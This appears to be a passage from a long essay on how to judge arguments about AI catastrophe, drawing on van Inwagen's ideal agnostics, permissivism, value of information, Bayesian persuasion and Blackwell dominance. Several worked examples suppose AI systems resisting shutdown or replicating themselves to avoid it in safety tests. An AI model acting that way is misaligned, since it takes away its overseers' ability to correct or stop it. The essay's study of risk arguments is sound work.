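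As Hu explains, the debaters and the audience all have the highest possible intelligence and skill in logic. They weigh arguments honestly and have unlimited time and patience. Unlike the debaters, the audience starts with no opinion about the claim and no preference for either side, though its members would like to know the answer. The opponent's role is to raise every good objection, so a speaker can't win by leaving objections out.

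Van Inwagen imagines the agnostics as people of our own time and culture, who share its widely accepted beliefs on other matters, including some false ones. A successful argument can therefore have a false conclusion, and it can succeed in one century but fail in another. In his example, an argument that space is infinite might have convinced an audience in the eighteenth century but would not convince one today, because many scientists now think space could be finite. Similarly, an argument that AI is harmless because no computer can write a working program might have convinced an audience in 1960.

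*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2007) describes two stricter criteria that van Inwagen rejected before arriving at this one. The first requires an argument to start from indisputable premises and compel anyone who understands it to accept the conclusion. The philosopher Robert Nozick recalled that when he was young he wanted arguments so powerful that anyone who refused the conclusion would die. The second requires an argument to convert a determined opponent in an ideal debate. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical claim could meet either criterion.

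No argument in the adversarial collaboration succeeded by the second standard, since neither side converted the other. We can learn little from the project about success by van Inwagen's standard, because neither group was agnostic. The Harvard event is closer to what he describes, since Soares faced an opponent in front of an audience whose median estimate was in the 40–60% band. But the event lasted an hour, and many listeners already had views about the topic.

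### Does every argument fail?

Van Inwagen concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical claim succeeds even by his own, milder criterion. Able philosophers have long examined the famous arguments in conditions he considers close enough to ideal. He thinks that if one of these arguments could convert ideal agnostics, its conclusion would probably have won wider agreement among philosophers than any such claim has.

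Fischer and Tognazzini find it puzzling that van Inwagen rejected the first two standards because no argument could meet them, yet keeps a third with the same result. He could answer that the third standard is the right one and philosophers have simply failed to meet it. But then calling a particular argument a failure doesn't distinguish it from any other. The philosopher David Alexander adds that anyone who is agnostic about a philosophical claim would have to stay agnostic forever.

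Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, also deny that disagreement among real philosophers is good evidence that an argument fails. Survey figures in Hanna (2014), *Philosophical success*, give one reason for caution about such evidence. About 73% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 72% of those specialising in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know the arguments better, or theists may be more likely to choose that specialty.

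The same doubt arises about AI. If safety researchers find the case for catastrophe more convincing than other computer scientists do, this may be because they have studied it more closely or because people who find it convincing become safety researchers. The share of either group that is convinced would not show what an ideal agnostic would conclude.

### Whether an ideal agnostic is possible

Kelly and McGrath's main objection, as Hu reconstructs it, is that the ideal audience is incoherent. They consider the best argument anyone could wish for, which is obviously valid and uses only generally known premises. An ideally rational person would already know the premises and have drawn the conclusion, so nobody in the audience could be agnostic about it. The argument can't convert people who already agree, so it fails by van Inwagen's criterion. He can't avoid this problem by supposing that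 the audience doesn't know the premises, because they might then reject the argument even though nothing is wrong with it.

Hu replies that a person can reason with perfect logic without having connected everything they know. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people send flowers to graves, yet never have thought that people send reproductive organs to graves. They would see it at once if they considered the two facts together. An argument can therefore convert ideal agnostics by bringing together things they already know.

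But an ideal audience has unlimited time and patience, so before the debate it could work through every combination of the facts it knows, even the roughly 41 billion sets of four that can be formed from 1,000 relevant facts. Hu therefore gives the audience unlimited time only once the debate starts, and assumes that it is no better than ordinary people at noticing connections. Hu argues that if a connection is so obvious that ordinary people make it unaided, the debaters will have made it too, and will have nothing to debate.

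This makes the audience coherent, but it also makes an argument's success depend on how much thinking the agnostics did beforehand. The "second species" argument might convert agnostics who had never connected human dominance over other animals with AI, but it wouldn't change the estimates of those who had. Hu's definition doesn't specify how much of this thinking an ordinary person of our time has already done, and that amount has surely changed since 2022.

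### How many agnostics, and how convinced?

Hanna thinks van Inwagen's criterion lacks two things it needs, one of which is a standard of evidence. Van Inwagen compares his audience of agnostics to a criminal jury, which suggests that the agnostics must find the conclusion true beyond reasonable doubt. A jury needs that standard because it is also deciding whether to punish someone, whereas the agnostics are only deciding what to believe. Hanna would set a lower standard, perhaps that the conclusion is more likely true than not, or substantially more likely.

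He also points out that stricter standards tend to be self-defeating. Someone who holds that philosophical arguments succeed only if they leave no reasonable doubt needs an argument for that view, and that argument will almost certainly leave reasonable doubt.

How strong an argument for the catastrophe claim must be depends heavily on the standard it has to meet and on the audience's prior. Hanna gives no percentages, but suppose "substantially more likely" means 75% and "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95%. The table shows the Bayes factor an argument would need to meet each standard.

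| Standard of evidence | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not (above 50%) | Anything above 1 | Above 9 |
| Substantially more likely (75%) | 3 | 27 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) | 19 | 171 |

If the audience starts at 50%, the slightest net evidence meets the weakest standard, so that standard is almost no test at all. It would also be odd to say an argument failed because it only raised a listener from 1% to 30%, since most people would want to know about a 30% chance of extinction. Van Inwagen considers a similar case involving "weighted agnostics", who think a claim very improbable but don't rule it out. He would accept a revised criterion under which an argument succeeds if it turns neutral agnostics into weighted ones.

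Fischer and Tognazzini suggest that success could come in degrees, according to how far an argument increases an agnostic's inclination to accept the claim. Some philosophical arguments would then succeed and others would not. But they notice that if a claim is quite probable, even a dull argument will move an agnostic who starts out neutral, so the agnostic should perhaps start with an inclination that matches the claim's objective probability. People who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about that probability. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy used a similar standard, with real judges instead of imaginary ones.

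Hanna also drops van Inwagen's assumption that ideal agnostics will all respond alike, because he thinks people could be free of bias and incompetence and still find different premises plausible. He therefore thinks an argument should count as successful if it would convince enough of the audience. He doesn't say how many is enough, but he rejects unanimity and very large majorities as too demanding. If 60 of 100 ideal agnostics accepted the case for catastrophe, Hanna could call it a partial success. A listener would still want to know why the other 40 were not convinced, and which group's beliefs were closer to the listener's own.

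### Knockdown arguments

An argument that no rational person could resist would meet the strictest standard of success and remove this difficulty. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) starts from van Inwagen's remark that all qualified philosophers would find such an argument compelling. Van Inwagen once thought there was an argument of this strength for Church's Thesis, a claim in mathematics, but changed his mind on learning that the mathematician László Kalmár had doubts.

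Ballantyne objects to defining knockdown arguments by whether experts agree, because experts can share a bias and some may never have heard the argument. Ballantyne prefers to ask whether rejecting the conclusion would be irrational. But a person can rationally hold back from accepting even a perfect proof, for instance if they wrongly believe they have just swallowed a drug that clouds their thinking. Ballantyne therefore calls an argument knockdown if it would be strongly irrational for anyone to reject its conclusion when they understand the argument and have no reason to doubt that they do.

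By this definition, a knockdown argument ought to produce agreement but may not. It can also have a false conclusion. Ballantyne thinks nineteenth-century physicists had knockdown arguments that light travels through a substance called the ether, which does not exist.

LeCun's rejection of the case for catastrophe therefore doesn't prove that the case isn't a knockdown argument. But anyone who claims that it is one must believe that he is strongly irrational or has misunderstood it. That is hard to believe of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who could accurately summarise most of the other side's main arguments.

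Ballantyne doubts that geology or physics could have knockdown arguments if philosophy has none. One reply, posted on PhilArchive, is that an argument can be knockdown in another field but beg the question when used to support a philosophical conclusion. Tests of AI systems can raise a similar problem. A careful experiment might establish beyond serious doubt that a system resisted shutdown. But if a speaker uses that result to argue that the system has goals of its own, a listener who regards AI as a tool can reply that the speaker has assumed what was in dispute.

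### Success for a particular person

Other philosophers judge an argument only in relation to real people, not an ideal audience. Hu quotes Richard Feldman's definition, under which an argument is good for a person if they have good reason to believe all its premises together, have good reason to think the premises support the conclusion, and know nothing that defeats the argument.

George Mavrodes proposed something similar for proofs of God's existence in 1970. He thought that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who hears it, but that an argument is cogent for a person only if it is sound and the person knows that it is. To be convincing for them, it must also have premises that they can know without first inferring them from the conclusion. Someone who already expects a catastrophe might accept only for that reason that people will fail to give AI systems safe goals. The standard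 argument about competent non-aligned agents could not be convincing for that person in Mavrodes' sense, even if every step were true.

Graham Oppy, another philosopher of religion, judges an argument by whether the people addressed believe its premises. If they believe the premises but reject the conclusion, the argument reveals an inconsistency that they need to repair. People who don't believe one of the premises can consistently reject the conclusion. On Oppy's view, the experts in Field's survey who regard AI as a tool get no reason to change their minds from the standard argument until someone argues for its first step.

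Van Inwagen would let a speaker use a premise that the opponent rejects, as long as the agnostics might accept it. This makes sense if the speaker wants to help undecided people. Oppy's test is more useful for someone trying to change LeCun's mind, and much easier to apply, because the speaker can ask LeCun what he believes.

Hu objects to defining an argument's success relative to real people. Hu argues that it would be strange to say Andrew Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem succeeds for mathematicians but fails for politicians who can't follow it. Hu adds that people could excuse themselves from studying a difficult argument by saying it isn't a good one for them. These are good reasons not to count a failure to understand against an argument, but weaker reasons to ignore disagreement about its premises, since a politician could in principle check Wiles' proof, while nobody can yet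 check what AI systems will do in 2070.

### What would an agnostic about AI catastrophe believe?

Applying van Inwagen's criterion to AI requires deciding how likely his agnostics think catastrophe is before the debate starts. They think neither side more likely to be right, which suggests a credence of 50%, but whether 50% is neutral depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Someone who gives equal weight to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" arrives at 50%, while someone who gives equal weight to catastrophe, AI that is strategic but correctable, and AI that never becomes strategic arrives at one third.

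A person also can't assign 50% to every version of the claim. Someone who gives 50% to extinction by 2050 and 50% to extinction by 2100 is certain that it won't happen between those dates. Someone who gives 50% each to human extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and a good outcome has probabilities that add up to 150%.

Two agnostics at 50% can also disagree about every premise of the standard argument. The table gives the probability of each premise if the earlier ones are true.

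| | First agnostic | Second agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pursue goals | 90% | 40% |
| Goals incompatible with human welfare | 80% | 30% |
| Systems gain power | 60% | 50% |
| All three premises true | 43% | 6% |
| Catastrophe if any premise is false | 12% | 47% |
| Catastrophe overall | 50% | 50% |

The second agnostic mostly fears other dangers, such as people using AI to build weapons. If the opponent in the debate convinces both agnostics that AI systems will have goals compatible with human welfare, and nothing else changes, the first agnostic's probability of catastrophe falls to 12% and the second's only to 47%. The first now thinks a catastrophe unlikely, while the second is still close to undecided, so whether the opponent's argument succeeds by van Inwagen's criterion depends on which agnostic we consider.

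#### An average of expert opinion

A second answer is that agnostics should start from what informed people think on average. This requires choosing experts. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. Superforecasters, from whom the Future Fund planned to draw a neutral jury, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament.

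Setting an agnostic audience's prior by averaging the two sides' estimates requires choosing a type of average. The adversarial collaboration ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while averaging them in log-odds (logarithmic pooling) gives about 1.7%. An argument with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise an agnostic's probability of catastrophe from 10% to 50%, or from 1.7% to about 13%.

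A clear advantage of logarithmic pooling is that experts who agree on an argument's Bayes factor get the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after hearing it. With a factor of 3, the pooled estimate goes from 1.7% to about 5% either way. With ordinary averages, it ends at about 25% if the experts pool first and about 22% if they update first. But neither method produces a listener who is new to the subject, because the experts' estimates already reflect most of the arguments the debaters would present.

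#### No precise number

The third possibility is that an agnostic has no precise credence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains one way to represent this. Suppose a person has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. In Lohn's terms, Belief is the share of sides that the evidence shows to have a star, here 1/6, and Plausibility is the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance. A person who had to give a single probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one.

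For catastrophe, this gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows that the skeptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could both be consistent with a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005. The skeptics would then have strong evidence against catastrophe, at 0.4995, and the concerned group would have almost no evidence either way. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. Still, the example shows how people who seem to disagree about the case for catastrophe could instead disagree about the case against it.

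People who look equally neutral can be agnostic for different reasons. One may have no evidence, another strong but evenly balanced evidence, and a third a little evidence on each side. Suppose all three hear an argument that assigns 0.3 to catastrophe, 0 to no catastrophe and 0.7 to ignorance. Lohn describes Dempster's rule, which combines independent assessments of this kind by multiplying them together, discarding the contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest.

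| Agnostic | Belief and Plausibility before | Belief and Plausibility after |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 and 1 | 0.30 and 1 |
| A little evidence on each side | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.35 and 0.93 |
| Strong, balanced evidence | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.59 and 0.59 |

If conversion means a Belief above one half, the argument converts only the best-informed agnostic, but if it means a large rise in Belief, the argument works best on the one who knew nothing. The result also changes under Yager's rule, which Lohn offers as an alternative and which counts contradictions as ignorance. The best-informed agnostic's Belief then stays at 0.50 while the Plausibility rises to 0.65, so nobody's Belief passes one half.

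These measures distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence, which a single probability of 50% can't do. But they do not identify a neutral starting point. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results. For example, his formula for turning the three numbers into a probability divides the certainty that catastrophe will happen by the sum of the two certainties, so the agnostic who began with no evidence would be at 100% after this one modest argument.

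### Is there one rational credence?

All three answers involve a choice, and whether that choice is arbitrary depends on a dispute about rationality. According to uniqueness, a body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence in a claim, while according to permissivism it can allow several. Ballantyne connects this dispute with knockdown arguments, since if informed people can rationally hold a range of attitudes to every philosophical claim, no philosophical argument is knockdown.

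If uniqueness is true, there is one right audience, which starts with whatever credence the evidence available before the debate supports. Uniqueness would also give rational people the shared prior that Aumann's agreement theorem assumes. But the right audience would not necessarily be agnostic, because if the evidence supported a credence of 3%, an audience at 50% would be wrong.

The philosopher Roger White gave the best-known argument for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose the evidence permits a person either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. Instead of studying the evidence, they could take a pill that gives them one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so they would seem to have lost nothing. Since forming beliefs by pill is absurd, White concludes that the evidence can't permit both.

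Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum reply, in defense of permissivism, that rational people may have different standards for weighing evidence, and that several sets of standards could be equally reliable. If ten people reason in different ways and each is right nine times out of ten, they will sometimes disagree about the same evidence. But each has a good reason to trust their own reasoning over a pill that would give them the right belief only half the time. On this view, a person can't pick whichever belief they like, because their own standards still determine what they should conclude.

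This is a good answer where people can check how reliable they are. It is less convincing for the catastrophe claim, because nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. A permissivist can still say that no known rule derives one exact number from the present evidence. Van Inwagen seems sympathetic to permissivism. According to Hanna, he thinks a person can be justified in a belief that equally qualified people reasonably reject on the same evidence, perhaps because the person has some "insight" the others lack.

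If permissivism is true, an argument can succeed with one ideal audience and fail with another. Suppose the evidence allows any credence in catastrophe from 1% to 20%, and everyone agrees that an argument has a Bayes factor of 5. A listener who started at 20% ends at 56% and thinks a catastrophe more likely than not, while one who started at 1% ends at 5%. Someone has to choose which listener counts as neutral. Uniqueness would settle the matter in principle, but we still wouldn't know whether the one rational credence is 0.1% or 25%, so its defenders would have to argue for a number, as permissivists do.

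### No argument for every possible mind

These audiences are all people, or idealised versions of people. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more broadly that no argument would compel every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and for any argument that leads one mind to accept a conclusion, there could be another mind that takes in the same words and does something else. This applies even to elementary logic, since a mind might believe A, and believe that A implies B, without ever accepting B. Another might expect the sun not to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, and take each of its past mistakes as a sign that its method is about to start working.

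If Yudkowsky is right that no argument can persuade every possible mind, then doing so can't be the test of a good argument about AI or anything else. Anyone who calls an argument compelling must at least assume an audience that reasons in roughly the normal way.

But his claim about how minds would respond is compatible with uniqueness, which concerns how they ought to respond. There could be exactly one rational response to the evidence about AI even if some conceivable minds would never arrive at it, just as a mind's rejection of Wiles' proof would not make the proof any weaker.

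The claim also has little bearing on human audiences. People have similar brains and everyday experience, and nearly all of them learn from the past and accept simple logical steps. In Coppock's experiments, Republicans and Democrats responded to the same article by similar amounts. The same evidence could in principle shift the views of even LeCun and Yampolskiy. An argument about AI might persuade nearly everyone who understood it, and a human listener would have no reason to doubt it just because some possible mind would never accept it.

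## Changed decisions, and standards that hold for every prior

We could judge an argument about AI catastrophe by its effect on decisions instead of beliefs. Someone who already gives all their donations to AI safety may raise their probability of catastrophe from 40% to 60% without redirecting a dollar, while a legislator who goes from 4% to 6% may change a vote. This standard depends on what the audience wants as well as what it believes, so it seems even less likely to give the same verdict for everyone. But decision theory offers some comparisons that hold for every prior, and logicians have defined arguments that every audience should accept, whatever it values most.

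### The value of information

Suppose a listener is deciding whether to back a safeguard, such as a law requiring outside tests before companies release powerful AI systems. The safeguard costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 units if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. The listener should back it if their credence in catastrophe is at least 5%, because the expected loss it prevents is then at least 5 units.

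Now the listener hears an argument with a Bayes factor of 3. It changes their choice only if it raises their probability from below 5% to 5% or above. The odds at 5% are 1 to 19, so the prior odds must be at least 1 to 57, which is a probability of about 1.7%. A person at 0.1% rises to 0.3% and still declines the safeguard. A person at 20% rises to 43%, about as large a shift as the one for which the Future Fund offered $500,000, but they would have backed the safeguard without the argument.

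The value of information is how much better a person should expect their decision to turn out if they learn something before deciding. (The forecasting project used the same name for the expected reduction in uncertainty, regardless of any decision.) Calculating the value for a decision requires including every possible result, not just the alarming one. In the shutdown experiment from the first section, resistance has a Bayes factor of 3 and compliance 1/2, so seeing compliance could lead someone to drop the safeguard.

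A listener whose prior is 4% would not back the safeguard without more information. They should put the probability that the system resists shutdown at 21.6%, and seeing it resist would raise their credence to 11.1%. They would then back the safeguard, giving up 5 units to avoid an expected loss of 11.1, a gain of 6.1. Multiplying this gain by 21.6% shows that learning whether the system resists is worth about 1.3 units to them. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

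| Prior | Choice without the experiment | Result that would change it | Value of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Decline | None | 0 |
| 2% | Decline | Resistance | 0.16 |
| 4% | Decline | Resistance | 1.32 |
| 8% | Back | Compliance | 0.64 |
| 20% | Back | None | 0 |

The experiment is useful only to people whose priors are between about 1.7% and 9.5%. Its value is never negative, because a person who decides alone and gets information for free can always ignore it. But it is worth nothing to the two people at the ends of the table, even though its result would triple or halve their odds.

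### How the stakes move the band

The threshold for adopting a safeguard is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent if a catastrophe were coming. If the threshold is *t*, a Bayes factor of 3 changes the choice of anyone whose prior is at least *t*/(3 − 2*t*) but below *t*.

| Decision | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | Priors at which a factor of 3 changes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
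| The original safeguard | 5 | 100 | 5% | 1.7% to 5% |
| A much cheaper safeguard | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.1% |
| The original, with a one in ten chance of working | 5 | 10 | 50% | 25% to 50% |
| The original, for someone who also counts the loss to future generations | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.017% to 0.05% |

Each band is 1.6 bits wide, and only the bands for the much cheaper safeguard and for someone who counts future generations overlap. Someone with a prior of 3% would change their mind about the original safeguard but not in any of the other cases. If the same person also cared a great deal about future generations, they would have backed the safeguard before hearing the argument. So an argument can change one person's decision and not another's, even when they have the same prior and the same Bayes factor, because they care about different things.

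An argument can also change the decision without changing the estimated probability of catastrophe. If someone who puts the risk at 20% learns that the safeguard has only a one in ten chance of working, they should stop backing it. Commenters on the Future Fund's announcement complained that its contest seemed to exclude arguments of this kind, such as the argument that the risk from AI is high but hard to reduce. Another commenter compared two people who both put the risk at 50%, one because they have no idea what will happen, and the other because they think there is an even chance that more capable AI always ends in disaster unless its goals match ours very closely. The second person has a reason to support halting AI development that the first lacks, so an argument that persuaded the first person of the second's view could matter a great deal without changing their estimate.

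### When a tenth of a shift is worth a hundredth as much

Funders usually divide a budget among many projects instead of making one yes-or-no choice. In the discussion of the contest, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that moving such a funder a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving them all the way. A small shift affects few of the funder's decisions and improves each of them only slightly, so its value is proportional to the square of its size.

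In the discussion's worked example, a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and splits the budget evenly between projects suited to each case. If the funder's probability for one case rises to 51%, 1% of the budget shifts to projects suited to it, and each of those dollars does slightly more good. If the probability rises to 60%, ten times as much money shifts, and the average gain per dollar is also about ten times as large.

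The example assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on one world adds the same benefit. The best share of the budget for each world is then equal to its probability. If a funder moves from *q* to *p*, the gain from adjusting the budget, judged by the new probability, is

gain = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Moving from 50% to 51% gives 0.0002, and moving from 50% to 60% gives 0.0201, which is almost exactly a hundred times as much.

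The square rule only works for shifts from the same starting point. By the same formula, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about 0.0004, twice as much as the move from 50% to 51%, though it is a tenth as large in percentage points. So we can't use the rule to judge whether an argument did more for a skeptical funder or an undecided one.

It also fails for a single decision with a sharp threshold. In the safeguard example, moving someone from 4% to 4.9% is worth nothing. If someone is exactly at 5% and about to decline, moving them to 6% is worth 1 unit and moving them to 5.1% is worth 0.1, so a tenth of the shift is worth a tenth as much. The value is again proportional to the square of the shift if a person faces many such decisions with evenly spread thresholds, because a larger shift crosses more thresholds and goes further past each one.

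Small shifts can also add up. Cotton-Barratt expected many of them to cancel out, and if their directions are unpredictable and independent, valuing each shift by its square gives the right total on average. But if ten arguments each move a funder a tenth of the way in the same direction, their combined value is ten times the sum of their individual values under this rule.

Finally, the value of a shift depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose the funder is at 50% and an adviser believes the right figure is 60%. By the adviser's estimate, moving the funder from 50% to 51% is worth about 0.0038, nineteen times its value by the funder's own estimate. Moving the funder from 59% to 60% is worth about 0.0002 to the adviser. An advocate may therefore have good reason to work hard for a small shift that the audience considers trivial.

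### The prosecutor and the judge

So far the listener has used the information to serve their own aims. Someone who argues for a policy usually has aims too, and may care only about whether the listener supports it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much such a speaker can influence a rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing and why.

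Their main example involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge will convict if it is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation is less accurate. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt in 3/7 of cases when the defendant is innocent. Its Bayes factor in favor of guilt is therefore 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. The judge's prior odds are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are 1 to 1, which is just enough to convict. (Kamenica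 and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor wants.)

The judge convicts all of the guilty 30% and 3/7 of the innocent 70%, which makes 60% of all defendants. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but is still right to convict each time. Bayes' theorem requires only that the judge's posteriors average out to the prior. Here they are 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, for an average of 30%.

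This is a great success for the prosecutor, but it doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30% of defendants and correctly acquits 40%, so is still right 70% of the time. The value of information is zero even though the investigation changes the verdict in most cases. An argument may therefore change many decisions without improving them on average, and a campaigner who counts votes won is using a different standard from a voter who wants to vote well.

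The prosecutor's success also depends on knowing the judge's prior. If another judge starts at 10%, the same evidence raises their odds of guilt from 1:9 to 7:27, or about 21%, so they never convict. To persuade this judge, the prosecutor would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, from an investigation that wrongly points to guilt for only one innocent defendant in nine.

For AI catastrophe, we can replace the judge with a minister who will support a ban on some kind of AI system if she thinks the probability of catastrophe is at least 50%. A campaigner could commission a test that comes back positive whenever the danger is real, and often when it isn't. The campaigner would have to choose the test before knowing the result, and publish the result whatever it was. A preregistered safety test comes close to meeting these conditions, but a book or talk doesn't, because its author already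 knows the evidence and can leave some of it out.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their theory to litigators, lobbyists and salespeople. An economist's LessWrong post, *bayesian persuasion*, connects it with AI, but discusses the dangers of AI systems that persuade people, not arguments for catastrophe. One contributor there expects it to be practically impossible in most cases to list the possible states of the world, as the theory requires. This is a serious difficulty for the catastrophe claim, because people who divide up the harmless futures differently can get different Bayes factors from the same report.

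### When the two sides begin apart

A campaigner and a skeptical minister will rarely share a prior. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, extend the theory to a sender and a receiver with different priors. They assume that each knows the other's prior, that neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, and that the two agree on how likely each experimental result is in each state of the world.

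Under these assumptions, anyone who knows both priors can work out the receiver's posterior from the sender's, without knowing what the experiment was. If a prosecutor starts at 30% and a judge at 10%, the prosecutor's odds are about 3.9 times the judge's, both before the experiment and after any result. When the prosecutor reaches 50%, the judge is at 21%. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement does not give the sender "more ways" to persuade the receiver.

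It can still give the sender more reason to try. They describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat puts in effort equal to the benefit he or she expects from the project. The actual benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2.

| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 1.5 | Benefit of 2 | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Bureaucrat | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |

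The bureaucrat is already more enthusiastic than the politician, who expects that revealing the whole truth would discourage the bureaucrat. But suppose the politician runs a trial that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the estimate rises to about 1.83. The politician gives the second result a 90% chance, and so expects the bureaucrat's effort to rise from 1.7 to 1.8 on average. The bureaucrat gives the second result only a 60% chance and expects no change on average.

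Alonso and Câmara prove that if there are at least three possible states and the receiver responds smoothly to an expected value, then for almost every pair of priors some experiment benefits the sender, even if the sender's and receiver's interests are completely opposed. When the sender cares only about the receiver's action and doesn't gain from making it more variable, the sender thinks the favorable results of the best experiment are more likely than the receiver does.

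Differing priors may explain why industries fund studies that reveal only part of the truth. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist and a politician share a prior, and the lobbyist should commission either a fully revealing study or none. If their priors differ, a partly revealing study is often best. The same could be true of studies that AI companies or their critics pay for. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave a much higher probability than the skeptics did to testers finding that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. A concerned person who wanted to persuade skeptics would therefore have good reason to pay for such tests, and the skeptics would expect the tests to change very little.

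The general result also depends on letting the sender choose any experiment. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) considers only experiments in which better results always point towards higher states. Under that restriction, the sender does best to provide no information if the receiver's prior is already more favorable than the sender's in a suitably strong sense and the sender gains nothing from variability. The trial that helped the politician was not of this kind, because it separated the middle state from both extremes.

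Applying the result to a debate about AI also requires the two sides to agree on what each piece of evidence would mean, and often they don't. They can disagree about whether a laboratory head will issue a warning, but they must agree on whether such a warning would be an admission of danger or a form of advertising. Alonso and Câmara apply the result to bureaucrats, elections and public spending, where a well-designed trial may come closer to meeting this condition.

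### Blackwell dominance

All these calculations start from a particular prior. In the early 1950s David Blackwell showed how to compare sources of information without one. A source here is anything that gives different messages with known probabilities in each state of the world. One source dominates another if a person deciding alone would do at least as well with it, whatever their prior and whatever the decision. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the second source by adding noise to the first.

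Suppose an assistant records the result of the shutdown experiment and writes down the wrong one a tenth of the time. The record then shows resistance with a probability of 58% if a catastrophe is coming and 26% if not, instead of 60% and 20%. The original experiment dominates the record, because the record is the experiment's result plus noise.

A third source is a rare alarm, which sounds with a probability of 10% if a catastrophe is coming and 1% if not. The alarm sounding has a Bayes factor of 10, but silence has a factor of about 0.91 and so provides little reassurance. The table compares the value of each source for the decision about the safeguard.

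| Prior | Shutdown experiment | Careless record | Rare alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4% | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 8% | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0 |

The experiment is never worse than the careless record, whoever uses it. The experiment and the alarm can't be ranked this way, and neither can most pairs of sources, because which is better depends on who will use it. Only the alarm can persuade the person at 1% to back the safeguard, and only the experiment can persuade the person at 8% to drop it.

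Blackwell's comparison also assumes that people agree on the likelihoods, meaning the probability of each message in each state. Two people who disagree about how often dangerous systems resist shutdown may disagree about which of two different tests is more informative. But if someone writes a summary using only a full set of test records, the records are at least as informative as the summary for every reader. This holds even if readers interpret the records in opposite ways, as long as they agree on how the summary was produced from them. A rule requiring AI companies to publish full test records instead of summaries would therefore give each ideal reader at least as much useful information, whatever that reader thought about catastrophe. Real readers have limited time, and publication might help criminals or competitors, so this doesn't settle whether the rule is wise.

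A more basic limit is that dominance applies to a source before anyone knows its message. A listener at 4% who sees resistance will back the safeguard, and may waste 5 units because no catastrophe was coming. The experiment was still worth running, but dominance doesn't measure how strong its result is or whether that result misled anyone.

Someone judging a talk like the one Soares gave at Harvard already knows what the speaker said. To use Blackwell's standard, they would also have to estimate how likely the speaker was to give that talk if a catastrophe was coming, and how likely if it wasn't. If a campaigner would give the same talk in either case, every other source is at least as informative as the talk, even if the audience leaves convinced. The standard can't rank an argument that only draws out the consequences of what listeners already know, because an ideal reasoner would learn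 nothing from it. It is therefore much better suited to comparing research programs, testing regimes and disclosure rules than to comparing essays.

### Persuading someone whose prior is unknown

A campaigner who writes for the public has to choose one message for people with different priors. If most pairs of sources are unranked, no message will be best for everyone, but the campaigner can choose the one that does best in the worst case, which economists call robust persuasion.

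*Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a sender who knows only that the receiver's prior belongs to some set, and who judges each experiment by how it would do with the least helpful prior in that set. In one example, a drug company designs a trial knowing only that the regulator gives at least a certain probability to the drug being safe enough. The company's best trial hedges against this uncertainty, and leads to approval in more states of the world than its best trial would if it knew the regulator's prior.

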